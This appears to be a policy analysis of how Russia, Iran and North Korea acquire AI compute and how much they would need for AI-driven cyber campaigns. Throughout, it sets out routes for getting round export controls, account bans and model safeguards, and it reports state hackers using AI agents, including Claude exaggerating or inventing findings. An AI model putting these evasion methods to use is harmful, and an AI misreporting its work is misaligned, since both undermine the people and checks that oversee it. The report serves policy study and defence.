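Smugglers usually start with a company in a country that can legally buy the servers. The company orders them under its own name, then sends them on, often through other companies and with false or vague paperwork. American controls forbid this because they require permission for each re-export, while European controls generally apply only to the first export from the EU. Since December 2023 the EU has required exporters of some sensitive goods to include a clause in their contracts banning re-export to Russia, but CSIS, a Washington research institute, found no equivalent clause for Iran.

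The UAE was long Iran's main channel. CSIS found that 95 percent of the UAE's direct non-oil exports to Iran in 2024 came from other countries, and that free-trade zones in the UAE helped to disguise sensitive items. Iran International cites an EU report that names the UAE as the main source of the hardware behind Iran's AI work, followed by China, Turkey and India. But the UAE closed its embassy in Tehran in March 2026, after Iran began firing missiles and drones at the UAE. Iran had fired more than 2,800 by May. CSIS expects trade to move to Pakistan, the Caspian Sea and direct purchases from China. Its study covers machine tools, engines and drone parts. Accelerators come from different sellers but could take the same routes.

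Researchers can sometimes detect smuggling by comparing customs records. Iran, for example, records far more machine tools arriving from Turkey than Turkey records sending. The documented volumes are a minimum, because a careful smuggler avoids creating such discrepancies. Even so, an AI server is hard to hide because it weighs more than 100 kilograms, costs hundreds of thousands of dollars and comes from a handful of manufacturers. The chips in Russian drones are much easier to smuggle, so a steady supply of them shows little about Russia's ability to equip data centres. Sokolov describes a reconnaissance drone that navigates with an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a module that fits in the palm of a hand.

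Once the servers are in place, the owner has to keep them running without the manufacturer's help. In 2024, Meta published unusually detailed failure figures from training Llama 3 on 16,384 H100s. Faulty GPUs or their memory interrupted the work 220 times in 54 days. If every such fault required replacing the GPU, the cluster would lose about 9 percent of its accelerators a year. Training is hard on chips and some faults are repairable, so this rate is probably too high for most inference clusters.

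At that rate, a state with 1,000 accelerators would lose about 90 a year, and at $100,000 each it would have to spend $9 million a year to replace them. One dead chip can also stop a whole server if the model needs the memory of all eight chips. The owner can take one broken server apart to repair seven others, which keeps most of the servers working, but the number of servers falls every year.

Networking is another limit. A complete server includes fast links between its own accelerators, but joining several servers into a cluster requires special switches and cables, which the buyer has to smuggle separately and match to the servers. States that can't get them can still run one copy of a model per server. The lack of networking matters most for models too large for a single server, such as Kimi K3 on H200s. Delta's 20-chip design partly avoids the problem by putting more accelerators in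 one server.

### Electricity

Accelerators need a lot of power, but the numbers in these countries are small enough that national shortages matter less than they first seem to. Most smuggled chips use less than the 2.17 kilowatts that Shan and colleagues allowed per B200, so that figure gives a high estimate:

power needed = number of accelerators × 2.17 kilowatts

A stock of 1,000 needs about 2.2 megawatts, which one large diesel generator can supply. Even 50,000 would need only about 110 megawatts.

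Soliman argues that Iran lacks the stable power, modern grid and cooling that large data centres require, and The National reports persistent power cuts. The war has made the power supply worse. Most Iranian power stations burn gas, and Iran International reports that the country faces the winter with a third of its gas capacity lost. These are serious obstacles to a national AI industry, but an Iranian or North Korean security service that wants to run a hundred servers can give them priority on the grid or buy generators, which need fuel and some extra maintenance.

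Russia has far more electricity, and its likely stock of accelerators would use only a tiny part of it. But a large data centre needs a strong grid connection where it is built, and Ukraine regularly attacks Russian energy sites. Kiselev notes that Russian energy companies now pay for their own air defence.

### Three states beside one company

All of these stocks are small next to what a single large company buys. The research firm Omdia estimated that Microsoft bought about 485,000 of Nvidia's Hopper chips in 2024. ByteDance's order for 950PRs would come to 280,000 chips even at a deliberately high assumed price of $20,000 each. Armenia, a country of about three million people that borders Iran, can buy chips legally, and a company there plans to install more than 70,000 of Nvidia's newest GPUs by the end of 2027, according to NVIDIA's *Firebird Launches CIS Region’s Largest AI Factory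 in Armenia*.

| Owner | Accelerators | Date | Basis of the figure |
|---|---|---|---|
| Russia, documented | about 14,600 | 2021 and 2024 | published specifications and trade records |
| Russia, likely range | 10,000 to 50,000 | 2026 | the above, with the smuggling rate extended |
| Iran, before the Sharif strike | 250 to 3,400 | early 2026 | civilian budgets divided by estimated prices |
| Firebird (Armenia) | more than 70,000 | planned for end of 2027 | company plan |
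| ByteDance, one order | about 280,000 | 2026 | order value at $20,000 per chip |
| Microsoft, one year's purchases | about 485,000 | 2024 | Omdia's estimate |

Russia's total stock of accelerators may be a tenth of what Microsoft bought in one year, or as little as a fiftieth. The gap in computing power is wider, because the Russian total includes A100s and V100s that were already old when Microsoft bought its chips, and companies with legal access have since moved on to much faster ones.

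### Taking over civilian chips

A security service can't use the whole national stock of accelerators, because most of it is already in use. Sber needs its share for GigaChat, Yandex for its search engine, and cloud companies for their paying customers. But the Russian state has strong leverage over these companies. It controls Sber, and Kiselev describes GigaChat as a niche product used particularly by the state sector. Sokolov reports that in late 2025 Putin ordered the creation of a headquarters to direct the whole AI industry.

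The least disruptive chips to take are probably those that companies use to train their own models. A bank or search engine can pause a training run for a month without its customers noticing, and the service would get a large block of linked accelerators. But the pause would delay models that the Kremlin also wants.

States could also use accelerators that would otherwise be idle. If half of Russia's accelerators stand idle for eight hours each night, using them during those hours would be equivalent to having a sixth of the stock full time, or between about 1,700 and 8,300 accelerators. That would suit work that can stop every morning, such as translating intercepted messages, but would be awkward for a computer break-in that has to continue while the target's staff are at work.

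A permanent claim on a tenth of the stock would give the service 1,000 to 5,000 accelerators, and companies could probably absorb the loss. Taking half, or 5,000 to 25,000, would slow public services within hours, and the government would probably do it only briefly in a crisis. These shares are guesses about what companies could tolerate. The service would also be able to use fewer chips than it took, because they belong to several owners with different hardware and software. Secret work would need separate networks or engineers the service trusts.

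In Iran the state could claim a larger share, since it bought many of the accelerators itself and placed them at a university with close ties to the IRGC. Private owners would have little protection. Kiselev writes that members of the Iranian elite seized successful technology companies in the past, and the courts offered no defence. But even if an Iranian service had taken every accelerator on the civilian budget before the strike, it would probably have had no more than a Russian service could get by taking a tenth of Russia's.

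## Compute a state can use without owning it

A state that is short of accelerators can also use other people's. Its operatives can open accounts with American AI companies, buy tokens from Chinese ones, rent servers through a front company, ask a friendly government for capacity, or steal it. All of this is cheap compared with smuggling chips, but the owner of the machines may notice the activity and stop it.

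### What developers have reported about state-linked accounts

OpenAI publishes regular reports on the misuse it finds. By October 2025 it had disrupted more than 40 networks of users who broke its rules, according to MIT Sloan Management Review Middle East's *OpenAI Bans Accounts Tied To China, Russia, North Korea*.

OpenAI does not allow access from Russia, so Russian operators connect through virtual private networks (VPNs), which disguise a user's location. OpenAI's *Disrupting a new covert influence campaign from Russia* (2026) describes a group that promoted the International Burke Institute, a supposed think tank in Israel with a "sovereignty index" that flattered Russia. The operators wrote prompts in Russian and used ChatGPT to write comments, mostly in English, for five social media platforms. Typical posts got few views. ChatGPT did not write the institute's articles, and 34 of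 the 36 that OpenAI checked were copies of other people's work.

OpenAI's *Disrupting malicious uses of our models* (February 2026) covers accounts linked to Rybar, a Russian network whose main Telegram channel has about 1.4 million subscribers. One user asked for seven tweets in a single prompt, and OpenAI found six of them on X, posted by different accounts. The most popular had over 150,000 views and came from an account with more than 600,000 followers, while the least popular had 57 views and came from an account with 827 followers, so the audience probably mattered more than the text. Another OpenAI account, also likely Russian, wrote articles about African politics under the name of a scholar who does not appear to exist, and several African news sites published articles under that name.

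North Korean users mostly wanted help earning money. The country places IT workers in foreign companies under false identities. OpenAI's June 2025 report, *Disrupting malicious uses of AI*, describes accounts whose users wrote job applications in a way consistent with those schemes. Anthropic reported in August 2025 that North Korean workers had used Claude to get and keep jobs at American technology companies, and that some seemed unable to do the work without it.

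Google's *Adversarial Misuse of Generative AI* (January 2025) found that Iranian groups were the heaviest users of its Gemini model among state-backed hackers. Iranian groups also accounted for three quarters of its use by influence operations. Russian hackers used Gemini very little. Google suggested that they might be avoiding Western platforms to escape monitoring, and using Russian tools or models on their own machines instead.

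Bans are easy to get round on a small scale. Digital Watch's *OpenAI cracks down on misuse of ChatGPT by foreign threat actors* describes a Russian-speaking group that abandoned each account after using it once to improve one piece of malicious code. OpenAI's October 2025 edition of *Disrupting malicious uses of AI* covers a likely Russian influence operation that came back after a ban and had ChatGPT write prompts for other companies' video models.

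### What the reports reveal about dependence

These cases are weak evidence that Russia, Iran or North Korea depends on foreign compute, because most of the work requires little compute. Seven tweets come to a few hundred tokens. One gaming card running a 30-billion-parameter model could write thousands of tweets a day, so a shortage of accelerators cannot explain why Rybar's operators used ChatGPT. They may have found it convenient, or better at English.

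Chinese operators do the same, although they have good models at home. OpenAI's *PRC-linked influence operations are targeting AI debates in the US* (2026) describes two groups in China that used VPNs to reach ChatGPT. OpenAI could not determine why they preferred it to a Chinese model.

One Chinese case suggests that losing access to a hosted model may not hinder an operation much. In October 2025 a user linked to Chinese law enforcement asked ChatGPT to plan a campaign against Sanae Takaichi, who soon became Japan's prime minister. ChatGPT refused. Later that month the same user asked it to polish a status report, and OpenAI concluded from the report that the campaign had gone ahead anyway. The user's other reports mentioned DeepSeek and Qwen models running locally.

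An AI company can see only its own customers, so the reports also leave out models run elsewhere, such as in a government building in Moscow or Tehran. If Russian hackers rarely appear in Google's data, they may have little use for AI, or they may have enough compute of their own.

States can run larger jobs through hosted accounts. AISI estimates that a full-length break-in attempt with Claude costs $85, so 1,000 attempts would cost $85,000. A Chinese state group used Claude for a large espionage campaign in 2025. However, a customer with that much traffic is easier to detect than one who wants a few tweets, and the company hosting the model can read what the agents are doing.

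### The June 2026 order on Anthropic's models

The American government can also cut off access to a hosted model. On 12 June 2026 the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs American export controls, ordered Anthropic to deny all foreign nationals access to its two most capable models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026) explain in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations* that BIS cited a possible way round the models' safeguards against hacking. Anthropic could not sort its users by nationality in real time, so it withdrew both models from everyone.

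The order covered only those two models, and by 1 July the government had reversed its ban on Fable 5. Graylin and Rosenwasser, who oppose such controls, argue that foreign customers learned from the episode not to rely on American AI. The day after the order, the Chinese company Z.ai released the weights of GLM-5.2 and advertised that anyone in any country could run it.

A ban on foreigners would have done little to stop Russian or North Korean operatives, who already hide their location and could pose as Americans. The order cut them off because Anthropic shut out its legitimate customers too. A government could do that again in an emergency, but it is too expensive to be a routine defence against a few hidden accounts.

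### Hosted Chinese models

Chinese developers also sell access to their models, and AISI estimates that a break-in attempt costs much less with these models than with Claude. Any of the three states could pay for thousands of attempts.

Supply is also plentiful. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, Chinese open-weight models account for roughly 61 percent of use among the top models on OpenRouter, a service that passes requests to many hosts. Since anyone may host these models, a customer rejected by one company can often buy access to the same model from another.

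The main drawback is that the host can read the prompts. China's 2017 National Intelligence Law requires companies to support the state's intelligence work, so a Russian service that sent stolen documents to a model in China would have to assume that Chinese intelligence could see them. That risk may be acceptable for propaganda aimed at Europe, but much less so for anything that reveals Russian sources or targets.

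The Chinese government could also tell its companies to stop serving a particular customer. It has little reason to cut off Russia now, but it might if an attack were traced to a Chinese service and embarrassed it. American pressure could matter too. AIAIAI.FYI's *SemiAnalysis* (2026), a summary of the research firm's work, reports that Chinese developers may train at home and run more of their inference overseas. A Russian customer's prompts could then be processed in a country where the United States has more influence than it has in China.

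### Renting servers through a front company

A state that rents a server can load any model it has, including a stolen one, and remove its safeguards. The cloud company sees who pays, how busy the machines are and where the traffic goes, but it does not normally read what the customer is processing.

Hyperstack charged $64 an hour for 32 H100s, or $2 per chip. At that rate, 1,000 H100s would cost about $1.5 million a month, or $17.5 million a year. Buying 1,000 accelerators at the price Iranian buyers pay would cost about $100 million, enough to rent the same number of H100s for nearly six years. Even small operations could afford some capacity. One proposal that a Rybar user asked ChatGPT to edit or translate had an estimated budget of up to $600,000 a year. That is enough to rent 34 H100s, which can just run one copy of Kimi K3.

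To rent compute covertly, a state needs a company with a plausible business and a bank account in a country that cloud providers trust. Russia and Iran already use such companies to buy hardware. Renting is easier to hide because no hardware has to cross a border.

American sanctions prohibit much of this business. US companies may provide almost no services to Iran or North Korea. One exception is a 2022 licence for cloud services that help ordinary Iranians communicate online. The rules for Russia are narrower. Since September 2024 they have banned IT consultancy and some cloud services, mainly for business-management and engineering software. Separate sanctions cover Russia's intelligence agencies by name.

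These sanctions mostly bind American companies. A foreign company with Nvidia chips had more freedom, because American export controls applied to shipping a chip but not to renting it out. BIS took that position in 2009 and repeated it in 2014, as the law firm Wiley explains in *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* (2026).

### Customer checks

Cloud companies can catch a front company only if they look into who owns it. In January 2024 the Commerce Department proposed that American providers verify the identity of all their foreign customers. The proposal would also have required providers to report foreigners who trained large models that could be used in cyberattacks. The reporting rule did not cover inference, so a state that only ran a finished model would not have triggered it.

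The January 2026 rule that allows sales of H200-class chips to China came with a narrower set of checks. Buyers must screen their customers to prevent unauthorised remote access (Federal Register, 2026). According to PolicyRisk's *Nvidia Chips Get Green Light for China with Strings Attached*, exporters must also give BIS a list of intended remote users who are located in, or have a parent company in, Russia, Iran, North Korea or five other places. These checks cover only chips sold under the rule, and a front company registered in Turkey or the UAE would not appear on the list if its owners were hidden.

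Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) proposes that governments not only restrict chips but also verify cloud customers and control who can run what queries on advanced models, and at what scale. An adversary would then have to get round several barriers at once. The paper also warns that if each country acts alone, customers will move to the places with the weakest rules.

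### The rule of 19 November 2026

BIS partly closed the gap for rented chips in November 2026. BIS (2026) said the change was meant to stop buyers from using data centres in third countries to get round the controls on physical exports. The main target was China, whose companies had been renting Nvidia chips in Southeast Asia.

The rule also applies to companies from Russia, Iran and North Korea. It covers companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau or any country in Group D:5, the American list of countries under arms embargoes (Morrison Foerster, *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access*, 2026). All three states are on that list (Perkins Coie, *BIS publishes bold new artificial intelligence diffusion framework*).

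Suppliers now need a licence to send advanced chips to any data centre in the world if they know that it will provide such companies with more than 12 million units of total processing performance, a measure of arithmetic speed. An earlier American rule treated 790 million units as roughly 50,000 high-end GPUs. On that basis:

threshold ≈ 12,000,000 ÷ (790,000,000 ÷ 50,000) ≈ 760 GPUs

That limit is low for a Chinese AI developer but generous for an Iranian intelligence service, since Iran's whole stock may be no larger. It applies to each data centre, or to each group of data centres that share work as one system, so a state could stay below it by renting a few hundred GPUs in each of several unconnected data centres. A state could also hide its ownership of the customer, since the licence requirement depends on what the supplier knows. Under export law, knowledge includes being aware that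 something is very likely, so a supplier cannot escape the requirement simply by not asking.

*No Red Flags* (Nanos, Patel and Sherman, 2026) points out another gap: Chinese companies may still build data centres in the United States and use them from abroad. This helps the three states less, because sanctions would make it much harder for their companies to do the same.

The rule also requires exporters to get a licence to send advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, although Stan (2026) notes in *US curbs China’s remote access to AI chips in overseas data centres* that companies with American headquarters are exempt if they file monthly reports. Countries that tolerate evasion may face import restrictions. The rule formally scrapped an unenforced control on exporting the weights of some AI models.

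Data centres that already serve companies from the listed countries have until 17 February 2027 to get a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January. Companies reacted before either date. Nanos and colleagues relay a report that Nvidia told its manufacturing partners to stop sending AI servers to four Southeast Asian countries, and that data centres with Chinese tenants are trying to sell their chips. SemiAnalysis has tracked $12.58 billion of cloud business that companies delayed or cancelled after the rule, according to AIAIAI.FYI.

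A data centre that has just lost its Chinese tenants needs new ones, and may not look closely at a small company that wants to rent 200 GPUs and pays in advance.

According to American Action Forum's *Beyond Chips*, the House of Representatives has passed the Remote Access Security Act, which would extend export-control powers to cloud access. In early December, Nanos and colleagues still listed the bill as pending.

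### Capacity from a friendly government

China could lend more compute than any of the three states is likely to own. Nanos and colleagues estimate that more than 1.5 gigawatts of restricted Nvidia chips have ended up in China. At 2.17 kilowatts per accelerator, that would be about 690,000 accelerators. One percent would be 6,900, twice the highest estimate for Iran before the strike. IAPS's *Assessing Outcomes of H200 Exports to China* calculates that the January rule would allow legal sales of about 890,000 more, though Graylin and Rosenwasser report that the Chinese government has discouraged its AI developers from buying them.

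American customer checks are unlikely to reach smuggled chips in China, and they do not apply to Huawei chips. Western intelligence agencies would also find it harder to trace work done in China than in a commercial data centre in Malaysia. In return, the borrower would mainly provide political favours. However, Chinese companies are short of chips themselves, and the November rule makes the shortage worse.

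Russia could do the same for its allies on a smaller scale. Lending 1,000 accelerators to Iran or North Korea would take between 2 and 10 percent of Russia's likely stock. The loan would be a noticeable addition for Iran, which may have bought no more than 1,000 itself.

A lender can at least see how the borrower uses the machines, and can withdraw them if relations worsen. There is little public evidence that China or Russia has lent accelerators in this way, though such an arrangement would be easy to keep secret.

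### Stolen accounts and hijacked machines

In 2024 the security company Sysdig described attackers who used stolen cloud passwords to access hosted AI models, and estimated that they could cost a victim more than $46,000 a day. That would pay for about 540 of AISI's full-length break-in attempts at $85 each. But the victim would probably notice such a large bill, and could stop the theft by changing the password.

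Russian intelligence has probably used stolen access keys for a much smaller job. Google reported in November 2025 that APT28, a hacking group in Russian military intelligence, had deployed malware in Ukraine that sent requests to a Qwen model on Hugging Face's online service. Russia has enough hardware to run this 32-billion-parameter model itself, but a request to a well-known American website may attract less attention than one to a Russian server.

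A state that runs AI on hijacked machines doesn't need a provider at all. *AI Agents Enable Adaptive Computer Worms* (Guan, Blanchard and colleagues, June 2026) showed in an isolated test network that malicious software can run an open-weight model on the machines it infects. The attacker then pays nothing for the compute, and no AI company can cut off the attacker's access.

Hacked computers provide less capacity than their number suggests. Most have no powerful GPU, and ordinary internet connections are too slow for those that do to run a large model together. If a state ran a small model on 1,000 hacked computers with gaming cards, each producing 20 tokens per second for eight hours a day, they would generate about 580 million tokens a day. LMSYS's results imply that 14 H20s could match that output with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, a far better model, even on texts of 128,000 tokens.

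The owners of hijacked computers may notice that their machines are slow or hot, and security companies can study the attacker's software once they have a copy. Removing the software takes time because someone has to clean each machine. Hijacked computers are therefore more useful for keeping an attack going inside a network than as a general supply of compute.

### Whether outside compute removes the shortage

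For many purposes, a state can rent the compute it needs. With a few million dollars a year, a small intelligence service could rent more accelerators than its own government is likely to give it, and some operations need only a few accounts with a provider. A state that loses one supplier can usually find another. If it uses an open-weight model, it can load the same model on a new server within a day and continue.

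The opposing argument is that a state cannot rely on capacity that others can monitor and withdraw. The seriousness of this problem depends on the source of the compute. The speeds below are rough judgements.

| Source of compute | Who can end access | How quickly |
|---|---|---|
| Hosted American model | AI company or US government | minutes after detection, which may take months |
| Hosted Chinese model | AI company or Chinese government | minutes, if the government wants it |
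| Rented servers | cloud company, its bank or its government | hours to days after someone identifies the customer |
| Friendly government | the lender | immediately, but probably only after a political dispute |
| Stolen account | the account's owner | minutes after the owner notices |
| Hijacked machines | the machines' owners and security companies | weeks, one machine at a time |

Exposure can do more damage than the loss of an account. OpenAI's inquiry into the Burke Institute began with a few social media posts and led to the website, the index and a dozen Telegram channels. If the operators had generated those posts with a model on their own machines, OpenAI would have had no prompts to examine. The risk is greater for espionage, because an AI agent sorting through stolen files on a hosted model would show the provider which network the spies had entered.

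War makes foreign compute less dependable, though Iranian hackers reportedly still used ChatGPT for a small job during the 2026 war. An operation that needs a thousand rented GPUs every day for months would be much more vulnerable to a ban, a frozen bank account or a cut cable. The United States would also press other governments harder to close such accounts during a war.

A state can reduce these risks by keeping stolen documents and wartime tasks on its own accelerators and sending translation, propaganda and other less sensitive jobs abroad. Renting also suits short peaks in demand. An Iranian service with 500 accelerators of its own could triple its capacity for a month by renting 1,000 H100s for about $1.5 million, and it would lose little if the cloud company closed the account the month after.

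## How much compute a large cyber campaign needs

The stages of a large cyber campaign use compute differently. Attackers look for flaws in software, choose targets, break into networks and move through them, and sort what they steal. In every stage an AI agent reads far more than it writes, so the speed at which chips process input matters most. The node of eight H20s on which LMSYS ran DeepSeek-V4-Pro could process about 730 million input tokens a day, a convenient unit for comparing the stages.

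### The stages of a campaign

The jobs in this table are invented, but their sizes are plausible for an ambitious intelligence service. The last column assumes that every token is new to the model.

| Stage | Example job | Tokens | Days on one H20 node |
|---|---|---|---|
| Searching software for flaws | reading a program of 10 million lines 100 times | 10 billion | 14 |
| Scouting targets | reading 100,000 tokens about each of 10,000 organisations | 1 billion | 1.4 |
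| Breaking in and moving through networks | 10 attempts on each of 30 networks, at 100 million tokens each | 30 billion | 41 |
| Sorting stolen data | reading one terabyte of plain text once | 250 billion | 342 |

Scouting needs the least compute and is simple enough for a small model. Searching for software flaws takes more, but a state can do it months before an operation, and a single flaw in popular software may expose many targets.

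Sorting stolen data takes by far the most compute, and weak chips would be slow at it because it is almost entirely prefill. But a service can avoid most of this work, because much of a stolen terabyte is images, backups and duplicates, and a keyword search takes almost no compute. If that search narrowed the text to the most promising 2 percent, one node could read that 2 percent in a week. A smaller model would also help, since DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash needs about a sixth as much arithmetic as V4-Pro to read a token.

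Breaking in is the hardest stage to estimate, because nobody can predict how many tokens an agent will need or whether it will succeed. The best public evidence comes from government tests.

### AISI's study of open-weight models

In July 2026 AISI compared two open-weight models, GLM-5.2 and DeepSeek-V4-Pro, with earlier closed ones. In the first part of the study, each model had five attempts at each of 70 short tasks, with up to 2.5 million tokens per attempt. Someone with a technical background and little security experience could do the easiest 18 tasks, while the hardest eight required at least ten years in the field. GLM-5.2, released in June, did about as well as Claude Opus 4.6 from February. DeepSeek-V4-Pro matched Opus 4.5, released five months earlier. A model that used its full allowance on all 350 attempts would need only 875 million tokens, or a little over a day on one H20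 node.

The second part used "The Last Ones", a simulated company network of about 20 computers that takes an attacker 32 steps to get through. AISI estimates that a human expert would need roughly 20 hours. Each model had ten runs of up to 100 million tokens. GLM-5.2 matched Opus 4.6 up to step 11 and then stalled. It got about as far as Opus 4.5, which was almost seven months older. DeepSeek-V4-Pro did worse than Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and had never been among the best at hacking. AISI could not tell whether the models stalled because they lacked a particular hacking skill or because they could not sustain a long plan.

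AISI concluded from both parts together that open-weight models were four to seven months behind closed ones. The gap had been six to ten months in its internal tests of models from January to September 2025.

The open models were also cheaper. A full run cost $46 with GLM-5.2 and $1.19 with DeepSeek-V4-Pro, compared with $85 with either Opus model. On short tasks that both models solved every time, DeepSeek-V4-Pro cost $0.28 per task and Opus 4.5 cost $12.50. These figures use the developers' advertised prices, although AISI ran the open models through other hosts.

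The simulated network was much easier to attack than a well-run real one. It had no staff or software defending it, and the agents faced no penalty for setting off alerts. However, AISI did little to draw out the open models' full abilities and thinks it slightly underestimated them.

### Kimi K3 and a harder network

AISI and its American counterpart, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), then tested Kimi K3 on the same network. CAISI (2026) reported that Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, compared with step 11 for GLM-5.2 and 28.5 for the best American models. It completed every step in one run out of ten, while the two most reliable closed models did so in six and seven. Its safeguards did not stop it from attempting the attack, and the evaluators concluded that it can attack small, weakly defended company networks on its own once someone has given it initial access.

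Kimi K3 was much weaker at turning known software flaws into working attacks. In a test with 41 flaws in Chrome's JavaScript engine, it never gained full control of the program, the most serious result. The best closed models did so for 20 of the 41 on average. Irregular, a company that tests AI models for security risks, found in *Assessing Kimi K3 Against Offensive Security Benchmarks* that the model was far steadier over long tasks than GLM-5.2 but had no confirmed success on the company's hardest set of challenges, which uses real software and hardware. OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra solved 63 percent of the easy challenges in that set and 39 percent of the hard ones, according to the company's *Assessing GPT-6 Astra*.

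Open models may also trail closed models by more in hacking skill than in general ability. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found that the newer GLM-5.3 matched the scores closed models had reached six to seven months earlier. On Epoch AI's general index, open models have trailed by an average of four months since January 2026.

On 1 December AISI published results from a much harder network called Zero Energy. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) explains that this network has stronger security and, unlike The Last Ones, no route planted for the attacker to find. GPT-6.2 Astra solved it in all 12 runs and GPT-6 Astra in all 11 that finished, while the older GPT-5.6 Sol failed every time. Constantin's *GPT-6.2 Astra ‘blew through’ the UK’s hardest cyber test in five hours* (2026) reports that the typical successful run with GPT-6.2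 Astra took 15.4 hours and cost $168. With GPT-6 Astra it took 42.6 hours and cost $429.

Thesis9's *Can GPT-6.2 Astra Hack a Network on Its Own?* (2026) cautions that AISI had switched off the model's safeguards, no security team was watching, and a mistake in the set-up gave the model a head start. The comparison with GPT-5.6 Sol is still informative, because Astra always succeeded, for a few hundred dollars, at a task Sol always failed.

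Russia, Iran and North Korea cannot download either Astra model. If open-weight models stay six to seven months behind closed ones, an open-weight model will match GPT-6.2 Astra's hacking ability around the middle of 2027. AISI warned in July that the past gap cannot be used to predict whether open models will repeat the closed models' recent jumps.

### A day's work for 100 nodes

Suppose a state runs DeepSeek-V4-Pro with AISI's full allowance for each break-in attempt. If all 100 million tokens were new input, the time needed would be:

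time per run = 100,000,000 tokens ÷ 8,450 tokens per second ≈ 11,800 seconds, or 3.3 hours on one node

One node could then make 7.3 runs a day, and 100 nodes, containing 800 accelerators, could make about 730. Russia could supply that many accelerators from less than a tenth of its likely stock. For Iran, 800 would be a large share of what the country owned before the Sharif strike, and more than three times the lowest estimate of that total. A front company could rent 800 H100s for about $1.2 million a month at Hyperstack's price.

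Actual runs should need much less compute, because an agent mostly rereads text that is already in the KV cache. In coding sessions the cache can supply 95 percent of the input. That would leave 5 million new tokens per run, which one node could process in ten minutes at the same rate, or in 23 minutes at the slower rate LMSYS measured for short inputs. If output makes up half a percent of the tokens, as it did in SemiAnalysis's coding sessions, generating it adds about two minutes. On those assumptions, 100 nodes could complete between 5,700 and 12,000 runs a day. The state would need enough memory to keep each agent's cache while the agent waits for its tools. Without that memory, the number of runs would fall back towards 730 a day.

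DeepSeek's prices also suggest that caching saves a great deal of compute. At $2 per chip-hour, 3.3 hours on eight H100s would cost about $53. The $1.19 that AISI estimates for each run would buy about four and a half minutes on the same chips. Unless DeepSeek sells far below cost, the cache must have supplied nearly all the tokens in those runs.

Each run would still take hours. Writing 500,000 tokens (half a percent of 100 million) at 30 tokens per second takes more than four hours, and the agent also has to wait for its tools.

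### Larger models, longer runs and repeated failures

The example is optimistic in one respect, because DeepSeek-V4-Pro usually stalls partway through the network. A state that wants to get through the whole network would do better with Kimi K3, which uses about 2.1 times as much arithmetic per token. The table shows how this changes the daily total for 100 nodes, still assuming that all the tokens are new.

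| Model and assumptions | Runs per day | Completed break-ins per day |
|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 100 million tokens per run | 730 | few or none |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro, 1 billion tokens per run | 73 | unknown |
| Kimi K3, 100 million tokens, 1 success in 10 | 344 | 34 |
| Kimi K3, 1 billion tokens, 1 success in 10 | 34 | 3.4 |
| Kimi K3, 1 billion tokens, 1 success in 100 | 34 | one every three days |

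Caching at 95 percent would multiply these totals by roughly 8 to 16. Hardware limits would lower them. Kimi K3 does not fit on one H20 node, so the operator would have to link several, and the model still runs poorly on chips of that generation. The success rate is the least certain number in the table, because one success in ten runs is statistically compatible with a true rate anywhere from under 1 percent to over 40 percent.

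Even the last row gives about ten completed break-ins a month, which many intelligence services would consider worthwhile if the targets were valuable. But the calculation assumes every run has the same chance of success. If a model always gets stuck at the same step, as the open models in AISI's July study seemed to, more runs won't produce more break-ins.

### What an attacker gains from more compute

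Hacking is one of the tasks that benefit most from inference scaling. AISI's *Evidence for inference scaling in AI cyber tasks*, written with Irregular, found that each doubling of the token limit raised the success rate by about the same number of percentage points. About 8 percent of the tasks were solved only when the limit rose from 10 million to 50 million tokens. Even these long attempts cost only about $10 on average and never more than $60.

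Higher token limits also let models do longer tasks. According to AISI, the best models could reliably do hacking tasks that take a person about two hours with 2.5 million tokens, and about 14 hours with 50 million. Thus 20 times as many tokens allowed tasks seven times as long. No model completed The Last Ones with a limit below 30 million tokens.

An attacker with few chips has to decide when to give up on a run. Irregular proposes measuring the cost per success:

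cost per success = cost of all attempts ÷ number of successes

When the token limit per attempt is very low, nearly every attempt fails, so the average number of tokens used per success is high. Raising the limit lowers that average at first, then increases it, because the additional tokens go mostly to runs in which the agent has already made a fatal mistake. AISI and Irregular both found this pattern in their data. A state could find the most efficient limit for its own model by practising on test networks, and would then get more break-ins from the same chips.

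*Beyond Success Rate* (Kassianik, Nelson and Singer, 2026) compared attack and defence on the same basis. The attack test used 39 challenges from hacking competitions, with three tries at each. The small DeepSeek-V4-Flash solved 76 percent with a limit of $0.80 per try and 86 percent with a limit of $2.10. The four challenges it gained at the higher limit cost about $4.60 each, compared with an average of $1.03 at the lower limit. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 solved 94 percent. The small model came that close by making more tool calls, an average of 145 per try against GPT-5.5's 21. This helps a state that has plenty of time but only modest chips, at least on short problems.

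The results for defence looked different. The models answered 31 questions about two simulated attacks by searching through security logs. Doubling DeepSeek-V4-Flash's spending limit from $2.10 to $4.20 raised its score only from 73.0 to 73.9 percent. The strongest models did better because they searched more selectively. However, the questions have been public for years, and some models could answer many of them without looking at the logs.

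The study also shows why a state might prefer open weights. Claude Fable 5 refused all 117 attempts at the hacking challenges and GPT-5.6 Sol refused 106, while the open-weight DeepSeek models refused none.

Adapting an open model can also improve its hacking performance at low cost. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) divided a compute budget between improving an agent beforehand and running it for longer, and raised its performance on simple hacking challenges by more than 40 percent for under $36.

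Extra inference compute can only partly make up for a weaker model. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute's *Inference Scaling and the Future of Training Compute Thresholds* estimates that a model trained with a tenth of the compute needs about 25 times as much inference to reach the same score. The smaller model needs even more inference on long, hard tasks, where larger models gain more from each token.

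Better software around the model can also help. The consultancy Booz Allen had 18 models try to break into a live network, and only Claude Mythos succeeded. *Booz Allen ranked 18 AI models on hacking* (Constantin, 2026) reports that a cheap program then closed the gap with Mythos by guiding the other models through the job. A state with good hackers and few chips could write such a program once and use it in every run.

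### Two real campaigns

In November 2025 Anthropic disclosed that a hacking group, probably working for the Chinese state, had used Claude to attack about 30 organisations around the world. Anthropic estimated that the AI did 80 to 90 percent of the tactical work. People chose the targets and approved the most important steps. The group broke into only a few of the targets. Claude sometimes exaggerated its findings or made them up, so the operators had to check them.

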